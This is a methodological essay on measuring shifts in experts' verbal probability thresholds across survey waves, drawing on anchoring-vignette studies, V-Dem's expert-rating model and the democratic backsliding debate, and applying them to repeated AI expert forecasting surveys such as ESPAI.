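Later tests have been less favourable. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping anchor?*, compared older English people's ratings of their own health with objective measures. If an objective measure shows how healthy people are, researchers can infer their thresholds from their self-ratings and compare these with the thresholds from the vignettes. Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected both assumptions for physical and mental functioning, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, a study of people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries, found that both assumptions failed between countries. Within individual countries, vignette equivalence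 held in some but not others.

*Validating the use of anchoring vignettes* (Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues, 2011) reports a more encouraging result for Irish students, who described their drinking in both objective and subjective terms. The best-fitting model assumed response consistency, and the vignettes brought the two kinds of answer closer together. Drinking may be an easy case, because students can picture someone else's evening in much the same terms as their own.

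Respondents don't always imagine the person in the vignette as the designers intend. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, describes earlier work in which older Americans seemed to ignore an instruction to imagine characters of their own age. They judged the characters by the standards of younger people, and the corrected figures implied that health does not decline with age. In her own experiment with 1,765 Americans, response consistency seemed to improve when the survey made the characters' age more prominent.

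She also points out that the two assumptions can conflict. If organisers match the characters to each respondent's age and sex, respondents may find it easier to apply their own standards to the characters, but they will no longer all read the same vignette.

A vignette about AI would face a similar conflict. A question about coloured balls in an urn means the same in every wave, but an expert may use "likely" differently for an urn and for the future of her field. A question about a company trying to automate its warehouse is closer to the subject, but a few years later experts may think the company's chances are better because the technology has improved. More of them would then call its success "likely", and the analyst would wrongly report that thresholds had fallen. She would also understate, or perhaps miss, the rise in confidence about AI.

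If progress in AI made every company in the vignettes look more likely to succeed by the same amount, the usual test of vignette equivalence wouldn't detect it. Researchers check whether respondents rank the vignettes in the same order or, as Bago d'Uva and colleagues did, whether the gap between two vignettes looks the same to everyone. A uniform increase would not change the order or the gaps.

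### Rating the same vignettes twice

Most vignette studies compare groups at one time. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020) is closer to a repeated survey, because patients rated the same cases again after three to six months. The researchers recruited 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis whose doctors expected their health to change, since such a change can alter a person's standards, and 93 came back. Each rated 16 vignettes about topics such as pain and vitality, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

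Individual ratings were unstable. The correlation measuring agreement between the two occasions, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.55 for the most consistent vignette and below 0.40 for nine of the 16. But the average rating changed significantly for only three vignettes. Topp and colleagues conclude that vignettes may be unsuitable for detecting response shift, at least with these patients and this questionnaire.

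That conclusion is reasonable for correcting one patient's score. A survey that compares averages can tolerate more random variation, because much of it cancels out. The small sample is a more serious problem for such a survey. The changes in ratings had standard deviations of 16 to 28 points, so with 93 people the average change had a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points. A real shift of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

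Vignettes also take time to read. Topp and colleagues first tried descriptions that covered all aspects of a patient's health, but people lost track of the details. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried pictures for the same reason. Pictures would be hard to use for AI forecasts, but organisers can limit the number of vignettes. King and colleagues usually used five to seven and found that the first two or three brought most of the benefit, if their levels were close to those of the respondents.

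### Asking for a word and a percentage

Organisers can also ask each expert for a word and a percentage about the same milestone. If c is the cut-off for "likely" and w is the spread of individual cut-offs around it, the share of experts who answer "likely" among those who give the percentage p is

share(p) = Φ((p − c)/w)

The cut-off is the percentage at which half of the experts choose "likely" or a stronger word. If it falls from 60% to 55% and w is 10 points, the answers change like this:

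| Percentage given | "Likely" or stronger, first wave | "Likely" or stronger, second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% |

The comparison holds the percentage fixed, so a general rise in confidence should not affect it. It requires no invented cases and measures thresholds on the questions the survey is about. Organisers can keep the two answers separate by putting other questions between them and varying which comes first.

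People don't report their beliefs exactly, and errors in the percentages can make a real rise in confidence look like a fall in the threshold. Suppose the average belief is 40%, the true cut-off for "likely" is 60%, and a fifth of the variance in the reported percentages is random error. Experts who report 65% then believe 60% on average. They are evenly divided over whether to say "likely", so the analyst puts the cut-off at 65%. If the average belief rises to 50%, the experts who believe 60% on average are those who report 62.5%, so the estimated cut-off falls by 2.5 percentage points even though nobody's threshold has moved.

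An analyst can correct for this error if she knows its size. She can estimate it by asking some experts for the same percentage twice, well apart in the questionnaire. She could also state the probability in the question and ask only for the word, which removes the error but turns the question into a kind of vignette.

The method also assumes that "60%" expresses the same confidence in both waves. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, show why numerical answers alone can't confirm this. They modelled forecasts of 166 political events by more than 2,300 people. In their model, the log-odds that a group reports are, on average, the log-odds that the evidence supports multiplied by a bias b, which is above 1 for an overconfident group. If b doubles and the log-odds that the evidence supports are halved, the predicted forecasts are the same. This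 is the same plateau as in the ordered probit, with numbers instead of words. Percentages are still a better reference than words, because experts use them in their work and they have a public definition, but the advantage is one of degree.

### Rating an old forecast by today's standard

A panel can use Howard's then-test, in which people rate their earlier state again by today's standard. The change in the rating measures recalibration only if they remember that state correctly, because

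then-rating − original rating = recalibration + memory error

In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) examined what people think about as they answer questions. They asked 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam to think aloud while answering questions before and after radiotherapy, typically 46 days apart. After treatment, the patients also re-rated the week before the first interview. They referred to the same period and described their condition in the same way as they originally had in only 60 of 162 answers. One man was thinking of the time before his cancer diagnosis.

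The test also assumes that people who rate the past and the present on the same day apply the same standard to both. The interviews do not support this either. The researchers counted 401 differences in reasoning between the two sets of ratings made on the last day, and 382 between the ratings made before and after treatment. The sample was small and the researchers had to interpret what patients said, but memory seems to fail even over a few weeks.

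The resulting errors are sometimes small. *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results*, a study of medical students, found that then-ratings of their earlier performance averaged less than 0.2 standard deviations below the original ratings. The students may have changed their standards, or some may have exaggerated how much they had learned. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee-ligament surgery, says that no valid method separates recalibration from memory error. It therefore ignored differences of less than 10 points on a 100-point scale. An AI survey with the same rule would miss a five-point drift.

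Hindsight can distort forecasters' memories of their earlier judgments. Suppose an expert gave a milestone a 40% chance in the first wave and called it "about even", and the milestone has since been reached. She may now feel that she always considered it likely. If so, her then-rating would be "likely", and the analyst would conclude that her threshold for "likely" had fallen to 40% or below.

The organisers of a forecasting panel have an advantage over a hospital because they have a record of what each expert believed, at least as a percentage. They can show an expert the 40% she gave earlier, without the word she chose, and ask which word she would use for it today, so she doesn't have to remember her belief. They can also test her memory by asking for the old percentage before they reveal it. She may still remember her old word and repeat it to appear consistent, which would hide drift.

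### Forecasts whose outcomes are known

The share of events called "likely" that actually happen depends on experts' accuracy as well as their threshold, so a rise in that share could come from a higher threshold or from excessive caution.

Suppose experts forecast four equally common kinds of event, whose real chances are 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%. In the first wave, they judge the chances correctly and call an event "likely" if its chance is at least 60%. They call three-quarters of the events "likely", and 75% of these come true. In the second wave, the threshold rises to 70%. The experts call only half of the events "likely", those with chances of 75% and 85%, and 80% of these events come true.

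If the threshold stays at 60% but the experts underestimate every chance by 10 points, they believe the chances are 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%, and call the last two kinds of event "likely". These are the same events as before, so half of all events are still called "likely" and 80% of those events happen. Any count that uses only the words and the outcomes will be the same under both explanations, however many events the organisers collect.

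Percentages can distinguish the two cases. If the threshold has risen, experts who give an event a 65% chance no longer call it "likely", and about 65% of such events happen. If experts have become too cautious, they still call such an event "likely", but about 75% of these events happen. Satopää and colleagues use outcomes in a similar way, choosing the scale of the bias that makes the combined forecasts best fit the outcomes. This assumes that the corrected forecasts are accurate and, like the Carlson-Parkin method, forces the group's beliefs to agree with events.

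The way in which organisers reward accuracy can also change what forecasters report. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Forecasters usually receive their reward when the event occurs, and people prefer early rewards. Let E be a forecaster's true probability that the event will happen in time, P the probability that it will happen early, and r the extra weight she gives to an early reward. With the common quadratic scoring rule, her best report is

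G = (E + Pr)/(1 + Pr)

If E is 40%, P is 20% and r is 0.5, her best report is 45%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence that forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, respond to this incentive. If an AI panel introduced prizes between waves, the events its members called "likely" could therefore come true less often, even if their thresholds and private beliefs had not changed.

A count can also be misleading if organisers make it too soon. A forecast that something will happen before 2030 could be confirmed in 2027 but can't be proved wrong until 2030. Events called "likely" will therefore seem to happen more often than they do unless the count includes only forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

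There are still few reference questions about AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had some experience in the field. Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for a type of danger, such as cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped one category. The median forecasts for the other three were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings rose. This is only weak evidence that the forecasters were too cautious, because if the questions were independent and those probabilities were exactly right, all three ratings would still rise about 12% of the time. The survey's numerical forecasts were wrong in both directions. The median forecast was 62% for a cybersecurity test, where the actual score was 82%, and 88% for a software test, where the actual score was about 81%.

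A survey would need about 1,100 independent events called "likely" in each wave to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% in how often those events happen. No survey about AI milestones will have that many. Resolved forecasts can show whether experts' percentages are roughly accurate, but they can't measure a small drift in what experts mean by words like "likely".

### A design for two waves

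A drift of five percentage points in the threshold is worth detecting because, in the example where "likely" answers rose from 30% to 45%, a fall in the threshold from 63% to 58% would account for about half of the rise. The AI survey design below aims to detect a change of that size by combining vignettes, percentages and returning respondents.

After the main questions, every expert rates four vignettes in random order. Each describes a project and gives the record of similar ones, for example: "Twenty companies have tried to automate this task within three years, and 11 succeeded. Another company is starting now." The four versions have 9, 11, 13 and 15 successes, giving chances of 45%, 55%, 65% and 75%, which lie on both sides of the probable cut-off. The wording and the answer options are the same in both waves.

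A randomly chosen half of the experts rate AI projects, and the rest rate unrelated projects, such as medical devices. If ratings rise equally in both halves, experts have probably lowered their threshold for "likely" in general. If ratings rise only for AI projects, experts may have changed how they use the word for AI, or they may think that progress has made the old record too pessimistic, and the vignettes can't distinguish between these explanations.

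A random subset of experts also gives percentages for the main milestones, separately from their answers in words. The rest answer only in words, so comparing the two groups shows whether asking for numbers changes the verbal answers. The organisers invite everyone from the first wave to return and add a new sample. The returning experts show how individuals' answers have changed, and comparing them with the new sample shows whether the makeup of the respondents has changed.

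The number of experts needed depends on how much their cut-offs vary. If each expert could state her cut-off exactly, and different people answered in each wave, the number per wave would be

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)²/5²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of five points. Vignettes need more people, because a verbal rating shows only whether an expert's cut-off is above or below the chance described. For a fall in the average cut-off from 60% to 55%, the numbers per wave are:

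| Standard deviation of experts' cut-offs | Stated cut-off | Four vignettes | One vignette, at 57.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 | 69 | 97 |
| 15 points | 142 | 156 | 221 |
| 20 points | 252 | 287 | 393 |

These figures assume that cut-offs follow a normal curve and that each expert applies hers consistently. Nobody seems to have measured the spread among AI researchers, so a pilot survey should measure it first. About 300 experts per wave would be enough even for the widest spread in the table, but would leave little margin for inconsistent answers. Detecting a shift separately in the AI half and the other half would take twice as many.

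Percentages are a less efficient way to find the cut-off, because an expert who puts a milestone at 5% or 95% provides almost no information about their cut-off. If beliefs average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and cut-offs have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a five-point drift would require more than 400 experts per wave to answer a single pair of questions. Asking each expert pairs of questions about several milestones would reduce that number, but not below 142, because cut-offs would still differ between experts. The percentages from a smaller subset can therefore confirm a large drift but not a five-point one.

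Surveying the same experts again makes the comparison more precise. If cut-offs have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.5 between waves, 71 experts who state their cut-off twice are enough. If experts' answers were as unstable as the patients' ratings in the study by Topp and colleagues, the survey would need between 85 and 240 such experts. Organisers should invite considerably more in the first wave, because some will not come back.

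None of these questions would detect a change in the milestone criterion. To detect one, researchers could use a different kind of vignette that describes an imaginary AI system, and ask experts whether the system would count as HLMI. For example, it might do all office work better and more cheaply than people but be unable to repair a pipe. This system does not meet the survey's definition, so if more experts accepted it in the second wave, their criterion would have loosened.

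## Expert ratings of democracy and the dispute over changing standards

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) models expert thresholds at a far larger scale than any AI survey. Its more than 4,200 experts rate countries on ordered scales, often for every year since 1900. According to their ratings, the average level of democracy in the world has fallen over the past decade. Some political scientists suspect that the experts have become stricter. V-Dem publishes the individual ratings and its statistical model, so outsiders can investigate this.

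### From ratings to a score

One V-Dem question asks how free people are from political killings by the state. The answers run from 0, where killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve of them, to 4, where there are none. About five experts rate each country independently. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turns their ratings into one estimate for each country and year.

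The model is an ordered probit in which the hidden quantity, z, is a fact about the country: its true level of freedom from political killings in a given year. Expert r perceives z with a random error whose standard deviation is σᵣ, and she has her own thresholds, τᵣ,₁, τᵣ,₂ and so on. The probability that she gives the k-th rating on the scale is

Φ((τᵣ,ₖ − z)/σᵣ) − Φ((τᵣ,ₖ₋₁ − z)/σᵣ)

Because all the experts on a country are trying to perceive the same z, the model attributes any disagreement between them to errors or differences in their thresholds.

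A smaller σᵣ means a more reliable expert. Suppose z is 1.0 and an expert's threshold for the top rating is 0.8. The probability that she gives the top rating is 58% if σᵣ is 1 and 66% if it is 0.5. If z falls to 0.6, these probabilities become 42% and 34%. Ratings from the more reliable expert respond more strongly to events in the country, so the model gives them more weight.

Most experts rate only one country, which makes it hard to tell who is strict. If Anna gives her country a 4 and Ben gives his a 3, the countries may differ or Ben may have a higher threshold. The model assumes that each expert's thresholds, divided by σᵣ, cluster around an average for experts on the same country, and that these averages cluster around a world average. After much experimentation, V-Dem fixed the spread at both levels at 0.2. If an expert's ratings provide little information about her strictness, her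 estimated thresholds will be close to those of other experts on the same country.

Overlapping ratings provide more evidence about experts' thresholds. "Bridge" experts rate a second country over a long period, and "lateral" experts rate several other countries for a single year, typically 2012. If Ben also rates Anna's country and gives it a 3, he is probably stricter than she is. Few experts know several countries well enough to do this, so since 2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, which experts can rate without knowing about any real country. V-Dem staff write each vignette to fall near the boundary between two ratings, because ratings of such cases provide the most information about an expert's threshold. In recent rounds, the share of returning experts who rated vignettes has often been close to 80%.

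Where overlap is scarce, the estimate depends heavily on its starting value. V-Dem starts each z at the average of the raw ratings, rescaled and weighted by the experts' stated confidence. An earlier version started every country at zero, which pulled countries with near-perfect ratings towards the middle. That version's estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013 and 2014, although that was the only period in which all the raters agreed that there were no political killings.

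### What the model holds constant

| Quantity | Can it change over time? |
|---|---|
| True level in a country (z) | Yes |
| Random error in a rating | Yes, but it averages zero |
| An expert's thresholds | No |
| An expert's reliability (σᵣ) | No |
| Country and world average thresholds | No |

V-Dem lets z vary freely from year to year. It tried models that tied each year's level to the previous year's, but in those models Germany's good post-war record raised its scores for the years of the Holocaust, even though every expert had put those years in the lowest category.

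The model, by contrast, assumes that an expert's thresholds are the same for 1900 and for last year. Suppose that after 2015 every expert raises the threshold for the top rating from 0.8 to 1.2, while z stays at 1.0. With σᵣ at 1, the probability of a top rating falls from 58% to 42%, as it would if z had dropped to 0.6 and the threshold had stayed at 0.8. Because the model doesn't allow thresholds to change, its estimates show the country becoming less free. The starting value falls too, because V-Dem calculates it from the same ratings.

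The model works better if only one expert becomes stricter. Her ratings then diverge from her colleagues', so the model lowers its estimate of her reliability and gives her ratings less weight. V-Dem also compares each expert's newest ratings with a prediction based on her past behaviour and the other experts' ratings. That check can detect a change in one expert's standards, but it also misses a change that all the experts share.

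V-Dem has good evidence that experts' standards depend on the period they have in mind. Its historical experts mostly rate the years before 1900, but they also rate 1900 to 1920, which the experts on the modern period rate too. Many of the historical experts gave the same countries higher ratings for the same years. Governments before 1900 were generally worse, so an ordinary government of 1910 looks good beside them, as range-frequency theory would predict. V-Dem adjusts the starting values for the average gap, and does the same for experts who joined after the first wave and rated only the years from 2005. Since 2020 it has also asked recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, and their ratings for the overlapping years have been closer to those of the original experts.

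These corrections adjust for differences between groups of experts, but don't help if the original experts have become stricter. Other researchers have let thresholds change over time in their models, though this requires them to hold something else fixed. Pemstein and colleagues cite Fariss's 2014 article on human rights, which models a changing standard of accountability and concludes that respect for human rights has improved.

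### Little and Meng's comparison

In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for a fixed reference in indicators that require little judgement. They reasoned that leaders undermine democracy mainly to stay in power. If democracy were declining on a large scale, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. Their main results, mostly for the years since 1980, were:

| Indicator | Trend |
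|---|---|
| Ruling parties' election victories | No clear trend since about 2000 |
| Winners' share of presidential votes and of seats in parliament | Generally falling |
| Whether several parties can compete (0 to 1) | Up from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Suspended elections, breached term limits and boycotts | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional term limits | Flat in recent decades |
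| Constitutional rules for removing or replacing leaders | Slightly more common |
| Leaders' attempts to evade term limits, 2000 to 2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, with no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

An index averaging 12 indicators kept rising slowly after 2000, while the scores from V-Dem and Freedom House, an American organisation that also relies on expert judgement, declined modestly. When countries are weighted by population, the index falls from about 2018, but that result depends heavily on India and China.

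Little and Meng express their suspicion in a simple formula:

change in average rating = true change + change in the experts' shared bias

They suggest several ways the bias could have changed. Experts may see more reports of abuse because the internet and the press now cover it more thoroughly, or they may judge the same abuse more harshly. In V-Dem's model, the first change would lower experts' perceptions and the second would raise their thresholds, and either would lower the ratings.

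Press and academic coverage of democratic decline grew in the years before 2020, which makes a shared bias plausible, though a real decline would also attract coverage. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, a reply to their critics, Little and Meng say they "do not provide any direct tests for coder bias". Their comparison shows that two kinds of measure have diverged, but not which one became inaccurate.

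The disputed decline is also small. Treisman, who welcomed their article, notes that global democracy is still near its all-time high even on the subjective measures. A modest shift in standards could therefore explain much of the decline.

### What the objective indicators miss

Freedom House replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the two sides disagree because they use different ranges of indicators. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues on the V-Dem team made the same argument in more detail in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They wrote that elected leaders now tend to weaken the press, the courts and civil society, areas that Little and Meng's index hardly covers.

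The index also distinguishes poorly between fairly democratic countries. Its correlation with V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.56 among countries that score below 0.4 on V-Dem's index but only 0.16 among the rest. One component grades the competitiveness of parliaments in seven steps, but in the first five the opposition has no seats. A democracy can therefore deteriorate a long way before it loses a point on this scale. In addition, 43% of the country-years lack at least a quarter of the indicators.

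Knutsen and colleagues add that the meaning of an objective indicator can drift. Researchers once looked for fraud in the second digits of official vote counts, because people who invent numbers tend to favour certain digits. Officials who know about the test can randomise the digits, which makes a clean result weaker evidence of an honest count. Similarly, a leader who wants to look democratic may avoid winning by a suspiciously large margin.

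Little and Meng reasonably answer that if leaders had become better at subtle manipulation, they should be winning more often, and they aren't. But this assumes that governments are as popular as before. If ruling parties used to win 65% of elections fairly, and would now win only 55% because they are less popular, manipulation that adds 10 percentage points would keep their win rate at 65%. Little and Meng acknowledge this possibility but know of no evidence for it. Popularity data that governments don't control would help more than further counts of election results.

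Some of the confusion comes from the word "objective". Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, distinguishes three aspects of objectivity when discussing the dispute. Knutsen and colleagues make a related point with a joke measure that counts a country as democratic if its name contains the word "democratic". All observers would agree on the scores, but the measure would classify North Korea as democratic.

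In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by mapping observable indicators onto subjective scores. They find that democracy has held steady or, at most, declined modestly. The mapping improves on a simple average, which gives term limits as much weight as the right to vote. But if leaders have switched to methods that leave no trace in the observable indicators, the new scores will miss them too.

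Language models are another possible reference. Weidmann, Faulborn and García used two of them to rate V-Dem's indicators in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*. A single model could rate 2012 and 2022 on the same day, so its standard would have no time to drift. But it has learned from much of the same press coverage that may have influenced the experts, and the article's title suggests that such models aren't neutral either.

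### Testing the experts

Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs of growing pessimism in V-Dem's own data. They concede that the model probably couldn't correct for experts who all became stricter in the same years. They found little evidence that this had happened, though their tests vary a good deal in strength.

Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries fell significantly on the electoral democracy index, 11 rose, and more than 100 showed no significant change. Scores on questions about freedom of expression, censorship and the repression of civil society were among those that fell most often, while scores on questions about elections fell least. This uneven pattern is good evidence against a large bias that affects every country and question equally, but it can't rule out a small one. If experts' pessimism lowered every country's score by 0.02, few individual changes would be significant,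 yet the world average would still fall by 0.02. Experts may also have become stricter mainly about the press and civil society, because those subjects were in the news.

The second test checked whether experts had revised their old ratings, which they are allowed to do. If they had become harsher, some should have lowered their earlier ratings. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed their scores for any variable in 2019 or later, and the changes did not tend towards pessimism. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test would miss an expert who rated the latest year more strictly but left her old ratings alone. Her ratings would show a false decline. An expert who applied the stricter standard to every year would not create this problem, because her old ratings would fall along with her recent ones.

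In a third test, Knutsen and colleagues checked whether countries' scores had begun to move together. They calculated the average and spread of the one-year changes for each year, and found that the changes had, if anything, become more varied. But a bias that lowers every country's score by the same amount doesn't alter the spread. If the true changes in three countries are −0.02, 0 and 0.02, a shared bias of −0.01 turns them into −0.03, −0.01 and 0.01, which are equally far apart. Such a bias would show up only in the average. The averages were tiny, but a bias as small as 0.003 a year would add up to 0.03 over a decade.

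In the fourth test, Knutsen and colleagues looked at disagreement between experts. They found no systematic pattern for election boycotts, which are fairly easy to establish. But experts disagreed more about recent years than earlier ones when rating whether elections were free and fair, which takes far more judgement. That would happen if some experts had become stricter and others had not, though it could also mean that recent elections were harder to judge. If all the experts had become stricter together, their disagreement would not have increased.

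In 2024 some of the same researchers surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who took part that year (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). Of those surveyed, 88% said that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about the country they knew best.

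To find out whether the first view causes the second, Marquardt and colleagues asked about half of the experts about the world before asking about their own country, and reversed the order for the rest. They also asked about the quality of local restaurants, which should have nothing to do with world democracy. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the averages were:

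| Trend in the expert's country | World question later | World question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Marquardt and colleagues conclude that prompting experts to think about world democracy made them more pessimistic about restaurants but not about democracy, their own subject. The data don't support so sharp a contrast, because the two intervals mostly overlap and the one for democracy includes effects larger than the estimate for restaurants. The experiment also tests only the effect of having just thought about world democracy, not the effect of reading about its decline for years, which these experts had done regardless of question order.

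The researchers then compared the survey answers with the experts' V-Dem ratings from 2012 to 2023. For the questions in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, ratings were linked nearly twice as strongly to an expert's view of her own country as to her view of the world (0.16 against 0.09). In a simulation, the survey's mostly pessimistic experts lowered their ratings by a median of 3% of the rating scale's length, while equally optimistic experts would have raised them by 4% of its length. Marquardt and colleagues say that experts' pessimism or optimism plays a minor role at most.

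The link is small compared with the whole scale, but not compared with the decline in dispute. The average change in these ratings was also −0.03. The experts' average view of the world trend was 0.18, where 0.5 means no change, and 0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18) is about 0.03. If the link were entirely causal, experts with a neutral view of the world would on average have reported no decline in their own countries. It is probably not entirely causal, because an expert who notices more abuses at home may generalise from them to the world. The result still does not rule out a bias as large as the decline.

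Recent events could also distort ratings without any lasting change in standards. Experts rate the latest year while its crises are still unfolding, and a scandal may seem less serious five years later. Knutsen and colleagues say this effect is difficult to assess directly. Marquardt and colleagues cite Weidmann's 2024 article on recent events and the coding of cross-national indicators as part of a growing literature on expert bias.

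Ratings from V-Dem's later recruits provide a partial test for both problems. Recruits who joined before 2020 generally rated the years from 2005 onwards, so they judged 2005 to 2012 later than the original experts did. If standards have been rising, each new group of recruits should have rated those years lower than the previous group did. Pemstein and colleagues attribute differences between recruits and original experts to personal quirks or a shorter frame of reference, and adjust for them. Sorting these differences by year of recruitment could show whether rising standards also contribute, if V-Dem recruited similar people throughout.

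### What carries over to forecasts

A forecasting survey can't adopt V-Dem's model unchanged, because the model assumes that all experts on a country are rating the same underlying value, z. If one AI researcher expects human-level AI in 2035 and another expects it in 2080, they hold different beliefs, which the survey is meant to measure. V-Dem's model would treat part of that difference as error and the rest as a difference in thresholds.

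A V-Dem expert's rating is wrong if alarming news makes her see more repression than there is. But if exciting news makes an AI researcher expect faster progress, her belief has changed, and the survey should record that even if the news misled her. Little and Meng's two sources of bias, press coverage and changing standards, both cause errors in a measure of democracy, but only a change in standards is threshold drift in a survey of beliefs.

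Objective indicators are a weaker check on forecasts than on ratings. Test scores and computing budgets describe AI today, and researchers with the same figures can reasonably disagree about 2050. If experts start predicting earlier dates while the indicators barely move, they may have changed their thresholds or learned something the indicators don't capture.

Short-range forecasts can at least be compared with outcomes. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that experts who rated American democracy more favourably made less pessimistic and more accurate predictions. Experts who had completed only one or two of the group's surveys were the most pessimistic and the least accurate, while those who had completed ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate. Practice may have improved their forecasts, or the poorer forecasters may have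 dropped out. Either way, adding many new experts to the panel could make the average forecast more pessimistic.

Some of V-Dem's methods transfer to AI surveys. The past stays fixed, so an AI survey could ask every new sample to rate the pace of progress in the same past period, such as 2012 to 2016. If later samples rated it slower, their standard for "fast" would probably have risen, although hindsight might also affect their answers. V-Dem is also exploring comparisons in which experts say which of two cases ranks higher. Researchers could likewise say which of two AI milestones will come first. Their answers wouldn't depend on a threshold for "likely", but would give only the order of the milestones, not their dates.

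V-Dem's handling of vignettes is less suited to a survey that uses them to measure drift. In 2018, V-Dem replaced around 20% of its worst-performing vignettes, which is sensible for comparing countries but would weaken the link between waves in such a survey.

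## What differs between waves of AI expert surveys

ESPAI has repeated most of its questions almost word for word since 2016. But each wave reaches different researchers, and the organisers also make choices about answer formats, invitations and calculations. Any of these can change a published forecast date even if AI researchers' expectations stay the same. Several of the effects are larger than a plausible drift in the meaning of "likely", so an analyst needs to rule them out before attributing a change in forecasts to shifting thresholds.

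### Two scales for the same words

ESPAI mostly asks for numbers, but a few questions offer words with a printed range beside each. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows, the organisers used two different sets of ranges in that wave. One set belongs to a question about the "intelligence explosion", the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years if AI systems did nearly all research. The other belongs to a question about interpretability, which asks whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a typical AI system's choices. The same belief can lead to different words:

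| Expert's belief | Intelligence-explosion question | Interpretability question |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Quite unlikely (0–20%) | Very unlikely (below 10%) |
| 15% | Quite unlikely (0–20%) | Unlikely (10–40%) |
| 30% | Unlikely (21–40%) | Unlikely (10–40%) |
| 50% | About even chance (41–60%) | Even odds (40–60%) |
| 70% | Likely (61–80%) | Likely (60–90%) |
| 85% | Quite likely (81–100%) | Likely (60–90%) |
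| 95% | Quite likely (81–100%) | Very likely (above 90%) |

An expert who gives both propositions an 85% chance answers "quite likely" to the question about the intelligence explosion and "likely" to the one about interpretability. If she gives both a 15% chance, her answers are "quite unlikely" and "unlikely". Anyone who compared only her words would think she held weaker views about interpretability.

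Combining categories solves most of the problem. Both scales have a boundary at about 60%, so an analyst can compare the share who chose either of the top two answers. In 2023 that share was 29% for the intelligence explosion and 20% for interpretability. The shares for the top answer alone aren't comparable, because one includes everyone above 80% and the other only people above 90%. Even the shared boundary is slightly unclear, because 60% belongs to both "even odds" and "likely" on the interpretability question, and it is a round number that many experts would have in mind.

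The mismatch has not distorted comparisons between waves so far, because the organisers added the interpretability question only in 2023 and report the intelligence-explosion answers on one scale for all three waves from 2016 to 2023. Making the two scales match would do more harm than leaving them alone. If a future wave used the interpretability ranges for both questions, experts whose estimate was still 85% would move from the top answer to the one below, and the results would falsely show a loss of confidence.

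Mistakes in published results can also look like changes of opinion. AI Impacts' web page lists the share who answered "very unlikely" on interpretability as 5%, but the five shares then add up to only 80%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives 26%, which must be right because it brings the total to about 100%. A chart in that paper's appendix matches the intelligence-explosion ranges to the wrong words, so that "quite likely" appears beside 0–20%.

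### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI asks researchers when they expect AI milestones to be feasible. The organisers randomly assign each respondent one of two question formats for the whole survey. Respondents given the fixed-probabilities format estimate how many years it will take for the chance that a milestone is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-years format estimate the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

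Neither format requires respondents to judge whether something is "likely", so drift in their threshold for that word can't directly change the results. Drift in how they understand other phrases could still affect their answers. According to Grace and colleagues, the fixed-probabilities questions ask about "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)". A respondent who pays more attention to the words than to the figures may give a year based on her own idea of a "high chance" instead of 90%. Experiments by Jenkins and colleagues on the order of words and numbers suggest this could happen.

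The two formats give very different results. Adamczewski lists the median answers about HLMI in 2023, before any processing:

| Format | Nearest date | Middle date | Furthest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

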